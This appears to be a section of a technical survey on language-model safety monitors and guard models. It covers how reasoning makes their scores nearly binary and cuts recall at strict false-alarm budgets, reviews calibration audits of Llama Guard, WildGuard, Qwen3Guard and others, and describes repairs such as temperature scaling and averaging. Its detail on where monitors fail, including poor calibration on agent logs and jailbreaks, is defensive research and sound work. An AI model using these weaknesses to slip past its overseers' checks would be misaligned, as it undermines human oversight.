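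They tested ordinary chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, three models trained to reason at length (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1), and models fine-tuned for one of the two tasks. Every model judged each case both directly and after reasoning. To make the reasoning models answer directly, they inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of the output. In both modes, they then filled in the start of the verdict field and read the probabilities of the two labels, so the modes were meant to differ only in whether reasoning came before the verdict.

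Some of the results, averaged over each task's test sets:

| Model | Task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, direct | Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | Safety | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
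| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned | Hallucination | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| K2-Think | Hallucination | 83.1% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 53.3% |

Across both tasks there are 19 such pairs. Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of them and lowered recall at a 1% budget in all 19. The fine-tuned safety model lost two thirds of its recall, but the drop varied widely across pairs and was sometimes slight, so that figure is a poor general summary.

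On XSTest's replies, the fine-tuned safety model with reasoning flagged 97.4% of the harmful cases and 17.9% of the harmless ones at the default threshold. Tightening the threshold to a 1% false-positive rate reduced recall to zero, and even at 5% recall was only 2.6%. Nearly all the harmful cases scored above 0.5, but enough harmless ones scored higher still to reach the false-positive limit first. Without reasoning, the same model caught 78.2% of the harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

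On the safety task, part of the accuracy gain probably comes from where the default threshold falls. Accuracy depends on how many cases land on the right side of 0.5, so a model can become more accurate while ranking cases worse. With reasoning, accuracy rose but AUROC fell for five of the nine safety models. The smallest Llama model, for example, went from 54.5% to 65.8% accuracy while its AUROC dropped from 0.80 to 0.73. An operator might have got much of the same gain by moving the threshold of the direct score. In hallucination detection, by contrast, AUROC rose for seven of ten models, so reasoning improved the ranking overall and made it worse only near the top.

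The counts for Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning show both effects. When it judged safety directly, it wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless cases at the default threshold. Reasoning cleared 705 of these and added 63, leaving 453. This is a large improvement for anyone who uses only the model's verdict, but recall at a 1% budget fell from 31.8% to 29.5% because the false alarms that reasoning did not clear had high scores.

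Reasoning does the most harm at strict budgets. At a budget of 0.1%, the fine-tuned safety model had a recall of 3.7% with reasoning and 19.8% without it. At 5%, its recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without it. On hallucination, QwQ-32B did about equally well in both modes at a 3% budget, but at 15% reasoning was ahead, 85% to 77%.

### Where the doubt goes

A direct score depends only on the case, while a score produced after reasoning also depends on the argument the model has just written. If the model concludes there that the request is a plea for illegal instructions, "unsafe" is almost the only word that fits next, even if the argument was weak.

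In symbols, let *x* be the case and *r* a piece of reasoning. The overall chance that the monitor calls the case unsafe is

P(unsafe | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(unsafe | x, r)

where the sum runs over everything the model might have written. The program reads only the last factor, for the one *r* that the model did write. Say 30% of the possible arguments for a harmless case conclude that it is harmful and then give "unsafe" a probability of 0.999, while the other 70% conclude the opposite and give it 0.001. The overall chance is 0.30, which would be a sensible score for a borderline case. But a single run returns either 0.999 or 0.001. Three times in ten, this harmless case ends up level with the most blatant attacks.

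*Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language models as judges, ran into this problem. Its judges could answer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways, but rarely did. The study tried to use the probabilities at the verdict token to find out whether "conflicting" had been a serious candidate. It concluded that when a judge reasons first, the verdict only repeats a decision already made in the written reasoning. A near-zero probability for "conflicting" is therefore no evidence that the judge never considered it.

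To track how confidence built up during reasoning, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token, added the opening of the verdict field, and read the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless request, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all the false alarms, it rose steadily towards 1 on both tasks and in every model they plotted. Some rise was inevitable because they picked cases that ended above 0.5, but the average ended near 1, far higher than that selection required.

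The fine-tuned safety model's direct scores often fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes were among the less confident ones. With reasoning, most scores, including those for mistakes, were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the reasoning affects the verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a simple classifier on a reasoning guard model's internal activations at the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The classifier's confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is fixed before it writes its reasoning, and that the reasoning merely justifies it. This is compatible with Chegini and colleagues' result, because a model can favor one verdict from the start and still become far more certain as it writes. But it doesn't explain their example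 that went from 9% to 99%, where the reasoning changed the verdict.

### Guard models that reason

Two studies from 2026 found the same weakness in reasoning guard models, though neither isolates the cause as well as Chegini and colleagues did. Na compared ResponseGuard, which rescores an answer after each sentence, with a 3-billion-parameter guard that writes about 238 tokens of reasoning per verdict. Nearly all of the reasoning guard's scores (99.8%) were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% budget.

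ResponseGuard's score comes from a single forward pass, and it detected harmful replies slightly better than the reasoning guard (an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6). The reasoning guard did better on harmful requests (78.7 against 75.9), mainly because of its results on requests with images. The two guards have different underlying models and training objectives, so these differences in F1 can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

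In the other study, Na's work on text, a reasoning guard with 1.24 billion parameters caught 10.1% of harmful cases at a 1% budget, while a smaller classifier that gives only a label caught 44.8%. These figures are similar to the 13.8% and 40.0% for the fine-tuned Llama model, but Na's two models also differ in architecture. The smaller one is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and generates nothing. Na also trained one Llama model with and without reasoning on the same data, and its F1 was 81.4 both ways. This is good evidence that reasoning did not improve accuracy for a model of this size, but it does not show how much of the gap in recall at the 1% budget comes from reasoning.

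### Asking the model how sure it is

If the verdict token has lost the doubt, the model might still be able to put it into words. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B on the safety sets. The prompt asked for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and they computed one score from the label tokens and another from the stated number. Recall at a 1% budget:

| Test set | Token score, direct | Token score, reasoning | Stated confidence, direct | Stated confidence, reasoning |
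|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 94.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| ToxicChat | 46.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 23.2% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 29.0% |
| BeaverTails | 20.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all nine | 30.6% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The zeros seem to come from the tie limit. Although the prompt allows 101 values, models tend to use a few round ones, and if more than 1% of harmless cases share the highest score they use, no threshold fits the budget. Over the whole range, the two scores ranked cases similarly, with rank correlations of 0.86 for direct answers and 0.81 after reasoning. But results under a strict budget depend on the order of the top-ranked cases, where the stated numbers are tied.

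Reasoning improved the stated confidence and worsened the token score, leaving the two nearly equal on average. After reasoning, the stated confidence was better on three of the nine sets. An operator whose reasoning monitor does not expose its token probabilities may therefore lose less than the overall comparison suggests, but the stated confidence can score zero on one kind of traffic and respectably on another. Of the four scores, the token score without reasoning was clearly the best.

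In the same experiment, the recall of QwQ-32B's token score after reasoning was 8.1% with the ordinary prompt and 16.8% with the prompt that asked for a confidence. The recall of its direct score hardly changed (31.7% and 30.6%). The prompts also differ in other wording, so the request for a confidence may not be the cause, but the result suggests that a prompt's wording about certainty can influence what a reasoning monitor writes.

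### Remedies that work on the score

The remedy that takes the least computation is to set the threshold on the log-odds, which needs no extra run of the model. It helps if the ties came from rounding. Liu and Zhao used it for Qwen3-30B, one of the models in their test of stored memories. At the default threshold, the model accepted between 96% and 99% of the unsupported memories. With a threshold on the log-odds, chosen so that the model rejected about one valid memory in ten, it accepted between 77% and 85%. This was still poor, but it shows that there can be usable thresholds among crowded scores. Only 2 of 400 cases had log-odds between −1 and 1, so nearly all of the differences that the new threshold used were at the extremes.

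The verdicts of Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B were too close to binary to support a tuned threshold, so Liu and Zhao gave up on tuning and used whichever label was more likely.

Only the order of the scores matters for a false-alarm budget, so crowding near 1 is not a problem in itself. A threshold of 0.9999 works as well as one of 0.9 if the harmful cases score above it and the harmless ones below. Converting scores to log-odds keeps their order, so it cannot repair a wrong one. When Chegini and colleagues plotted QwQ-32B's scores as log-odds, reasoning had pushed more harmless cases far towards the "unsafe" end, above many of the harmful ones.

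If one run gives 0.999 or 0.001 by chance, the average of many runs should approach the overall probability summed over possible arguments, which is 0.30 in the example. Averaging helps only if runs reach different verdicts, and in guard models they seldom do. Na had the 3-billion-parameter guard reason five times about each case, and two runs disagreed on 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. In the study of text guards, resampling changed about 5% of verdicts.

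If a guard calls a case "unsafe" with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at least 0.18 whenever *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9. An average disagreement of 2.5% therefore means that at most 14% of text cases can lie in that range. For the rest, the guard reaches the same verdict at least nine times in ten, so extra runs mostly repeat it. Averaging could still help if the false alarms were among the unstable cases. But harmless cases that the guard calls unsafe every time would keep the top score, and even a small number of them would exceed a 1% limit on false alarms.

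Work outside monitoring supports this. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had two Qwen3 models answer mathematics and multiple-choice questions eight times each, with their reasoning switched on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on than with it off. For example, on a set of hard science questions with four options, the chance rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. This measure is uninformative for a monitor with two labels, because two wrong verdicts on the same case are always identical.

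Another of Althoubi's results is more worrying for monitors. In the smaller model, a high probability for the answer was a sign that it was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, giving more weight to confident runs never reliably beat a plain majority vote.

### Remedies that change what the monitor does

Chegini and colleagues also tried telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if its certainty reached a set level, which ranged from 60% to 99%. This worked surprisingly well for reasoning monitors. On ToxicChat, asking for 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% budget from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. The instruction may act early enough to change the standard that the model's argument has to meet, so that fewer harmless cases end with a confident "unsafe". Direct answers improved less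 or not at all, but they remained better overall.

The most dependable remedy in these tests was to average the scores from both modes with equal weight. On the safety sets, averaging gave the five ordinary chat models roughly the recall of direct answers and often the accuracy of reasoning. For Qwen2.5-32B, recall at a 1% budget was 36.1% with direct answers, 24.1% with reasoning and 33.0% with the average, while accuracy was 80.5%, 81.8% and 82.2% respectively. Averaging adds little compute for an operator who already runs the reasoning, because the direct score takes one forward pass.

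Averaging works because the reasoning score is nearly binary. A case that the reasoning flags gets about 0.5 plus half its direct score, and any other case gets about half its direct score. Flagged cases therefore rank above the rest, and the direct score determines the order within each group.

For this to work, the operator has to average probabilities and not log-odds. Take a harmless case with 0.9999 after reasoning and 0.40 directly, and a harmful case with 0.998 and 0.85:

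| Case | Reasoning score | Direct score | Mean probability | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 4.4 |
| Harmful | 0.998 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 4.0 |

The harmful case has the higher mean probability, but the harmless case still has the higher mean log-odds because, on that scale, the meaningless difference between 0.9999 and 0.998 is larger than the useful one between 0.40 and 0.85.

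The average of the two scores can even do better than either score alone. On CovidQA, a set of questions about medical papers on COVID-19, QwQ-32B had to spot answers that the papers did not support. At a 1% budget, its recall was 26.6% with direct answers, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average of the two. K2-Think, DeepSeek-R1 and the two larger Qwen2.5 models also did better on this set with reasoning, but the smaller models and the two models fine-tuned for the task did not.

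Chegini and colleagues attribute the exception to the low number of mistakes. At the default threshold, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers in CovidQA, compared with 17.3% of harmless cases on the safety sets. A monitor with nearly binary scores has almost no operating point other than its default. If the false-positive rate there is already near the budget, the operator loses little recall by tightening the threshold, and reasoning is worthwhile. If the rate is 17% and the budget is 1%, the operator loses most of the recall. An operator can therefore get a fair idea of whether a reasoning monitor will suit a budget by counting how many harmless cases it flags by default.

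These head-to-head comparisons use models that are small or, by late 2026, old. Newer monitors can reason and still have thresholds to choose from, at least when the budget is loose. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* has every prompted monitor write a few sentences before its grade, and several of those running on Google's Gemma 4 caught more than 90% of harmful runs within a 10% budget. The monitor whose tied scores had kept its false positives on prompt injections at 86% or more met the budget when its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but it then caught only 22% of the attacks. Chegini and colleagues saw recall collapse at a 1% budget, so these results at 10% don't settle whether stronger models escape the problem. An operator can test a particular monitor by scoring the same labelled cases with and without reasoning and comparing recall at the budget.

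## Do a monitor's probabilities match how often it is right?

Usually they don't. Most of the guard models that researchers have tested are overconfident, so verdicts they give a probability of 95% are right less than 95% of the time. Corrections that take little work can bring the probabilities closer to the monitor's actual accuracy, but they don't change how it ranks inputs.

### Measuring the gap

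A monitor's confidence is the probability of the label it chose. If *p* is the probability of "unsafe", the confidence is *p* for an "unsafe" verdict and 1 − *p* for a "safe" one, so with two labels it is never below 0.5. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

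ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin *m* and N is the total. Suppose 100 verdicts fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 98%, and 54 of them (90%) are right. The second has 40 verdicts with an average confidence of 70%, and 30 of them (75%) are right. The gaps are 8 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8 points.

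A reliability diagram plots the same bins as a bar chart, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every bar reaches the diagonal exactly. Bars that end below it show overconfidence. In the example, one bar ends below the diagonal and the other ends above it. The ECE doesn't show this difference because it uses only the size of each gap, not its sign. The diagram doesn't show how many verdicts each bin contains unless a histogram accompanies it.

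The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the monitor's probability that a case is harmful and *y* is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one, so it requires no bins. Log loss averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The two differ most on confident mistakes. Before averaging, a harmful case with *p* = 0.01 adds 0.98 to the Brier score and 4.6 to the log loss, and one with *p* = 0.0001 adds 1.00 and 9.2.

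A useless monitor can do well on these measures. In the made-up example with five requests, Monitor B scored every request at 0.20, and it has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Monitor A ranked the requests perfectly but has an ECE of 73% and a Brier score of 0.68. The Brier score does reward a monitor for separating harmful cases from harmless ones, but it combines separation and calibration in a single number.

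ECE has other flaws. It pools "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, so overconfidence in one can cancel underconfidence in the other. Suppose a monitor gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence. Half are "unsafe" and right 80% of the time, and half are "safe" and always right. Overall accuracy is 90%, so the bin shows no gap. Wide bins also hide differences near the top of the scale, where strict thresholds lie. With 15 equal bins, a common choice, scores of 0.94 and 0.9999 fall in the same bin. Small test sets make ECE too high. If a bin contains ten verdicts from a perfectly calibrated monitor with 80% confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about 10 percentage points.

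### The first broad audit

Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of nine guard models on twelve test sets. Newer guards have since superseded these models. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge), and Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence of 90% or more. Reliability diagrams showed overconfidence in six of the nine models, all except MD-Judge and two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis guard.

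The averages for prompts need care because two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful items. On such a set, a monitor that calls everything unsafe with full confidence has an ECE of zero. Leaving those two sets out changes the order:

| Guard model | Average ECE, all seven prompt sets | Average ECE, the five mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% |
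| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% |

On the mixed sets the six guards are much closer together, and WildGuard no longer comes first.

Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts, where the ECE averaged 51% across the six guards that judge prompts. On the replies to those prompts, it averaged 20% across all nine guards. WildGuard's probabilities were probably too low for many of the attacks it caught. Its F1 of 92.8% on the prompts means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more than that share to the ECE, because confidence stops at 100%. WildGuard's ECE was 34.9%, so if both figures come from the same verdicts, at least 21 of the 35 points must come from bins where it was right more often than its confidence implied.

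The ECE for replies also depended on which chatbot wrote them. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on replies from Qwen and 37.3% on replies from Koala, but each group had only about 60 replies, so chance explains part of the difference. Every guard had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's replies, because GPT-4 had clearly refused the requests and refusals are easy to classify.

One cause of the poor calibration is that some guards partly judge the request when they are supposed to judge only the reply. Liu and colleagues replaced replies with a single blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% when the request was harmless and 16% when it was harmful. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in newer guards by pairing the same safe reply with a safe request and an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard flagged the reply 42 percentage points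 more often with the unsafe request. The flagging rates of ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which have separate prompts for judging requests and replies, hardly changed.

### Newer guards and unfamiliar formats

Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. Lek and colleagues compared thirteen models on seven test sets, including these:

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
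| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 12.6% | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same expected calibration error (ECE), but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high, which suggests it made mistakes with near-total confidence. Qwen3Guard ranked cases best of the thirteen models but had one of the higher ECEs.

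LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own model. It is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. To score a text, it hides some of the words and measures how well it can restore them, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. The score is

log-odds = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

so the result depends on many words of the text and not on one label token. It had the best average on all three measures, but its lead over Llama Guard 3 in ECE is less than one point, and each case takes several runs of the model.

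A guard's ECE depends on its settings and the test data, so published figures for the same guard can differ widely. Lek and colleagues report 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation test set, while *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5% for the same model and test set. Lek and colleagues ran the guard in its "strict" mode, which may explain much of the difference, since the F1 scores differ too (66 and 79).

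Pham and colleagues mainly studied what happens when the input differs from the training data. The same small Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 2% and 9% on ordinary prompts and replies, but between 40% and 49% on logs of AI agents and on cases where it had to apply a policy supplied with the input. All six public guards they tested, including those built specifically for agents or for custom policies, had an ECE above 30% on at least one of three such test sets.

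### General-purpose models and guards on the same items

Studies use different test items, which makes their results hard to compare. Hu tested six general-purpose models, four guards and three reference models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven existing test sets, half harmful and half harmless. Two AI judges mostly agreed with how the original labels had been converted to "flag" or "do not flag".

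The general-purpose models had an average confidence of 94% and were right 74% of the time. Their mistakes went in opposite directions:

| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | ECE | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 7.3% | 26.4% |
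| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 3.0% | 73.0% |

OLMo-2-7B has almost the lowest ECE but misses more than half of the harmful items, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged someone's account of coming out to their parents. The last two columns are more useful for seeing which way a model errs than for testing calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated monitor shows a gap when its harmful and harmless cases are scored separately.

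Hu concludes that the choice of model sets the balance between false alarms and misses. This conclusion is too strong, because all these rates come from the default threshold of 0.5, which an operator can change.

The four guards had lower false-positive rates than the average general-purpose model (4% to 19%, against 33%) and lower ECEs (8% to 18%, against 21%). These figures exclude a test set of moral judgments, which content-safety guards aren't built for. Some guards had been trained on data related to the test sets, and without those overlaps their average ECE was 13%. Two guards missed far more harmful items than the general-purpose average of 18%. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

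When Hu asked the six general-purpose models to state their confidence as a number, each model's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE fell from 19.5% to 8.6%. But the stated confidence was less useful than the token probabilities for picking out mistakes.

### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for overconfidence divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature *T*:

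p_T = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − s)/T))

As in ShieldGemma's formula, a temperature *T* above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves it towards 0 or 1. To choose *T*, a researcher finds the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases. The best temperatures for Hu's six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

Qwen2.5-32B needed a temperature of 5.9. A score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.60, and dividing by 5.9 gives 0.78, which is a probability of 0.69. A threshold of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20, which become 0.37, or a probability of 0.59. If the operator moves the threshold from 0.90 to 0.59, every case stays on the same side of it, so no decision changes. An operator who rescales the scores but forgets to move the threshold from 0.90 would flag almost nothing, because a rescaled score of 0.90 corresponds to an original score of about 0.999998.

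Temperature scaling therefore makes a threshold easier to interpret without making the monitor any better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. After scaling, a score of 0.59 can be read as a probability of roughly 59%, at least on data like the test set. The ROC curve doesn't change, because the scores keep their order. A monitor can also still perform poorly after its ECE improves. Scaling cut Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 36.8% to 11.8% by lowering its confidence towards its accuracy, which was only 54%. The model still wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items at the default threshold.

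Scaling reduced the ECE of Hu's models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Na reports a similar improvement for ResponseGuard, which gives only a label, from an already low 4.3% to 1.5%. Scaling helped much less when Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest and applied it to other sets. Llama Guard's average ECE for prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's for replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

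The likely reason is that Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, so both halves came from the same sources. Liu and colleagues also fitted a temperature on 100 examples from the training data for one of their test sets. This lowered Llama Guard's ECE on that set's prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the temperature fitted on XSTest lowered it to 26.0%. A hundred labelled cases from an operator's own traffic may therefore be more useful for fitting a temperature than a large public test set, although if harmful cases are rare, the operator would have to search for them.

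### Repairs that shift the scores

Temperature scaling can't help a monitor that leans towards one label, because it leaves log-odds of zero where they are. Other repairs add or subtract a constant instead, and they need no labelled cases. With L for the original log-odds, the four repairs are:

| Repair | New log-odds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | L / T | Labelled cases |
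| Contextual calibration | L − (log-odds for an empty input) | One extra run of the model |
| Batch calibration | L − ln(average P(unsafe) / average P(safe)) | A batch of unlabelled cases |
| Fitted offset | L + c | Unlabelled cases and an assumed share of harmful ones |

With two labels and a fixed prompt, all four keep the cases in the same order. The last three change verdicts at the default threshold, but an operator could get the same verdicts by moving the threshold instead.

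Contextual calibration treats the model's answer to an empty input as its bias. Liu and colleagues used a blank space, for which WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%. The correction therefore adds 5.3 to WildGuard's log-odds for "unsafe", which raises a request's "unsafe" probability from 1% to 67%. WildGuard's ECE dropped to almost zero on the two sets with only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set. The method assumes that an empty input should get equal probabilities for both labels. This is doubtful for a monitor, because an empty message is harmless and "safe" is the right answer.

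On average, contextual calibration lowered the ECE of each of the other five guards that judge prompts by only 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points, though Liu and colleagues call it impressively effective for prompts. It often made calibration worse for replies, raising MD-Judge's ECE from 11.4% to 33.3%.

Batch calibration estimates the bias from real cases. It averages the model's probabilities over a batch and shifts the scores so that a case with the average probability gets 0.5. This makes sense if about half the batch is harmful. In ordinary traffic, the average "unsafe" probability might be 1%, and the correction would flag every request above 1%. In the audit, batch calibration raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guards.

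*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) fits the constant more directly, though for logic puzzles rather than monitoring. Its method searches for offsets to the answers' scores that make a model answer "true", "false" and "unknown" as often as the researchers expect. Before this correction, one Qwen3.5 model answered "unknown" to 999 of 1,000 puzzles. On one puzzle whose correct answer was "true", the model's score was −5.89 for "true" and −3.49 for "unknown". The method added 3.25 to "true" and nothing to "unknown", so "true" won with −2.64.

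Accuracy on the 1,000 puzzles rose from 33% to 60%, and offsets fitted on only 25 unlabelled puzzles reached 58%. To check that the gain didn't just come from giving each answer the right number of times, Yan and colleagues shuffled the corrected answers among the puzzles. Accuracy fell well below the corrected result, so the scores had contained useful information that the default verdicts didn't reflect.

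The probabilities from a monitor that flags nearly everything, such as Llama-3.1-8B, might also contain information that its flags don't show. But the method requires knowing the proportion of each answer, and Yan and colleagues tested it only on balanced sets. With two labels, it is equivalent to moving the threshold until the share of flagged cases matches the assumed share of harmful ones. An operator seldom knows that share, and 25 requests to a public chatbot would probably include no attacks.

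Adding a constant to the log-odds also corrects for a change in the base rate. If a monitor is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, and the harmful and harmless cases in real traffic resemble those in the test set, the constant is ln(*b* / (1 − *b*)), where *b* is the harmful share of real traffic. At one attack in 10,000 requests, the constant is −9.2, and a score of 0.90 becomes a probability of 0.09%. Hu reports low ECEs after temperature scaling, but on balanced sets, so those probabilities would be far too high on traffic with so few attacks.

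### Training for calibrated risk

Instead of correcting a finished monitor, developers can train it to be calibrated. *UniGuard* does this by presenting each training case in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. Pham and colleagues compare the monitor's confidence on one version with the average probability it gives the correct label on the others. If the confidence exceeds that average by more than a set margin, they apply a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. They penalize confidence that is too low less heavily, because a low-confidence verdict can go to a reviewer.

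With the penalty, the guard had an average ECE of 7.9% on the three test sets in unfamiliar formats, compared with 30% without it. Temperature scaling gave 18.5%. It may have had the same problem as in Liu and colleagues' work, since Pham and colleagues fitted the temperature on their own synthetic data. Training for another purpose can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to score paraphrases consistently, and this improved their calibration about as much as temperature scaling did.

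Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a monitor to read the first few tokens of a chatbot's reply and estimate the probability that the finished reply will be unsafe. A yes-or-no label fits this task badly, because the same opening can lead to a refusal or to harmful instructions. To get a training target, they let the chatbot finish the reply 16 times from the same point, had a judge model mark each version, and used the share marked unsafe. If 4 of the 16 are marked unsafe, the target is 0.25.

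At each step, ProbGuard also receives the chatbot's 50 most likely tokens with their probabilities, blended into a single input, so it has information about words the chatbot nearly wrote as well as the text itself. Training minimises log loss against the target shares.

Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 baselines on three chatbots and three sets of prompts, after the first ten tokens of each reply. The baselines included ordinary guards such as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, monitors that check text as it is written, classifiers that read internal activations, and chatbots asked how confident they were. ProbGuard's average ECE was 3.7%, against 13.1% for the best baseline, a version of Qwen3Guard that checks text as it is written. Its average Brier score was 0.029, against 0.142. According to the abstract, ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine combinations of chatbot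 and prompt set, but in one of them the classifier ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE (9.4% against 9.9%).

The comparison favours ProbGuard because most of the baselines were built to judge the text they are given rather than forecast how it will end. The Brier scores are also lower than they would be on the usual definition, because they compare each prediction with how often the reply turns out unsafe instead of with a single outcome of 0 or 1. A prediction of 0.5 for a reply that turns out unsafe half the time scores a perfect 0 here and 0.25 on the usual definition.

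Most of the improvement seems to come from the training target. When Huang and colleagues gave the monitor only the tokens the chatbot had written, its ECE on one set of prompts was 1.8% for one chatbot, against 2.5% for the full version. For the other two chatbots, it was 4.1% and 0.6%, against 2.8% and 0.7%. The target is also rough because it is a share of only 16 samples, which has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points when the true probability is 0.5. When the researchers turned the shares into verdicts, 3.6% of cases got a different verdict from 16 samples than from 128.

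The targets also depend on which replies the judge labels unsafe. Huang and colleagues trained their own judge, which flagged 5.8% of the replies that one dataset labels safe, while GPT-5 flagged 41.4% of the same replies. A monitor trained on GPT-5's verdicts would learn much higher probabilities, but its ECE measured against those verdicts could be just as low.

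## How does fine-tuning change a monitor's scores?

Developers keep training their monitors to cover new attacks or a revised policy, and they swap the underlying language model when a better one comes out. Either update can shift the scores, even if the monitor stays just as accurate. An operator who keeps the old threshold then gets a different false-positive rate and recall.

### Why scores move when accuracy doesn't

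Guard models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is the log loss on the correct label token. For a harmful case with log-odds L, it is

loss = −ln p(unsafe) = ln(1 + e^(−L))

The loss on a harmful case is 0.049 at log-odds of 3 and 0.0025 at log-odds of 6. It never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the log-odds of harmful cases that the model already gets right, and lowering those of harmless ones. Once the model classifies every training case correctly, doubling all the log-odds reduces the loss without changing any verdict. The model's mistakes on new cases also become more extreme. If a harmless request has log-odds of 2, doubling them raises its score from 0.88 to 0.98.

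This would do no harm if developers had an endless supply of fresh cases, because log loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies. But developers have limited data and train the model on it several times, until the model fits the training cases better than it can fit new ones.

The mix of labels in the training data matters too. If *h* is the share of training cases that are harmful, Bayes' rule gives

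log-odds = ln(P(text | harmful) / P(text | harmless)) + ln(h / (1 − h))

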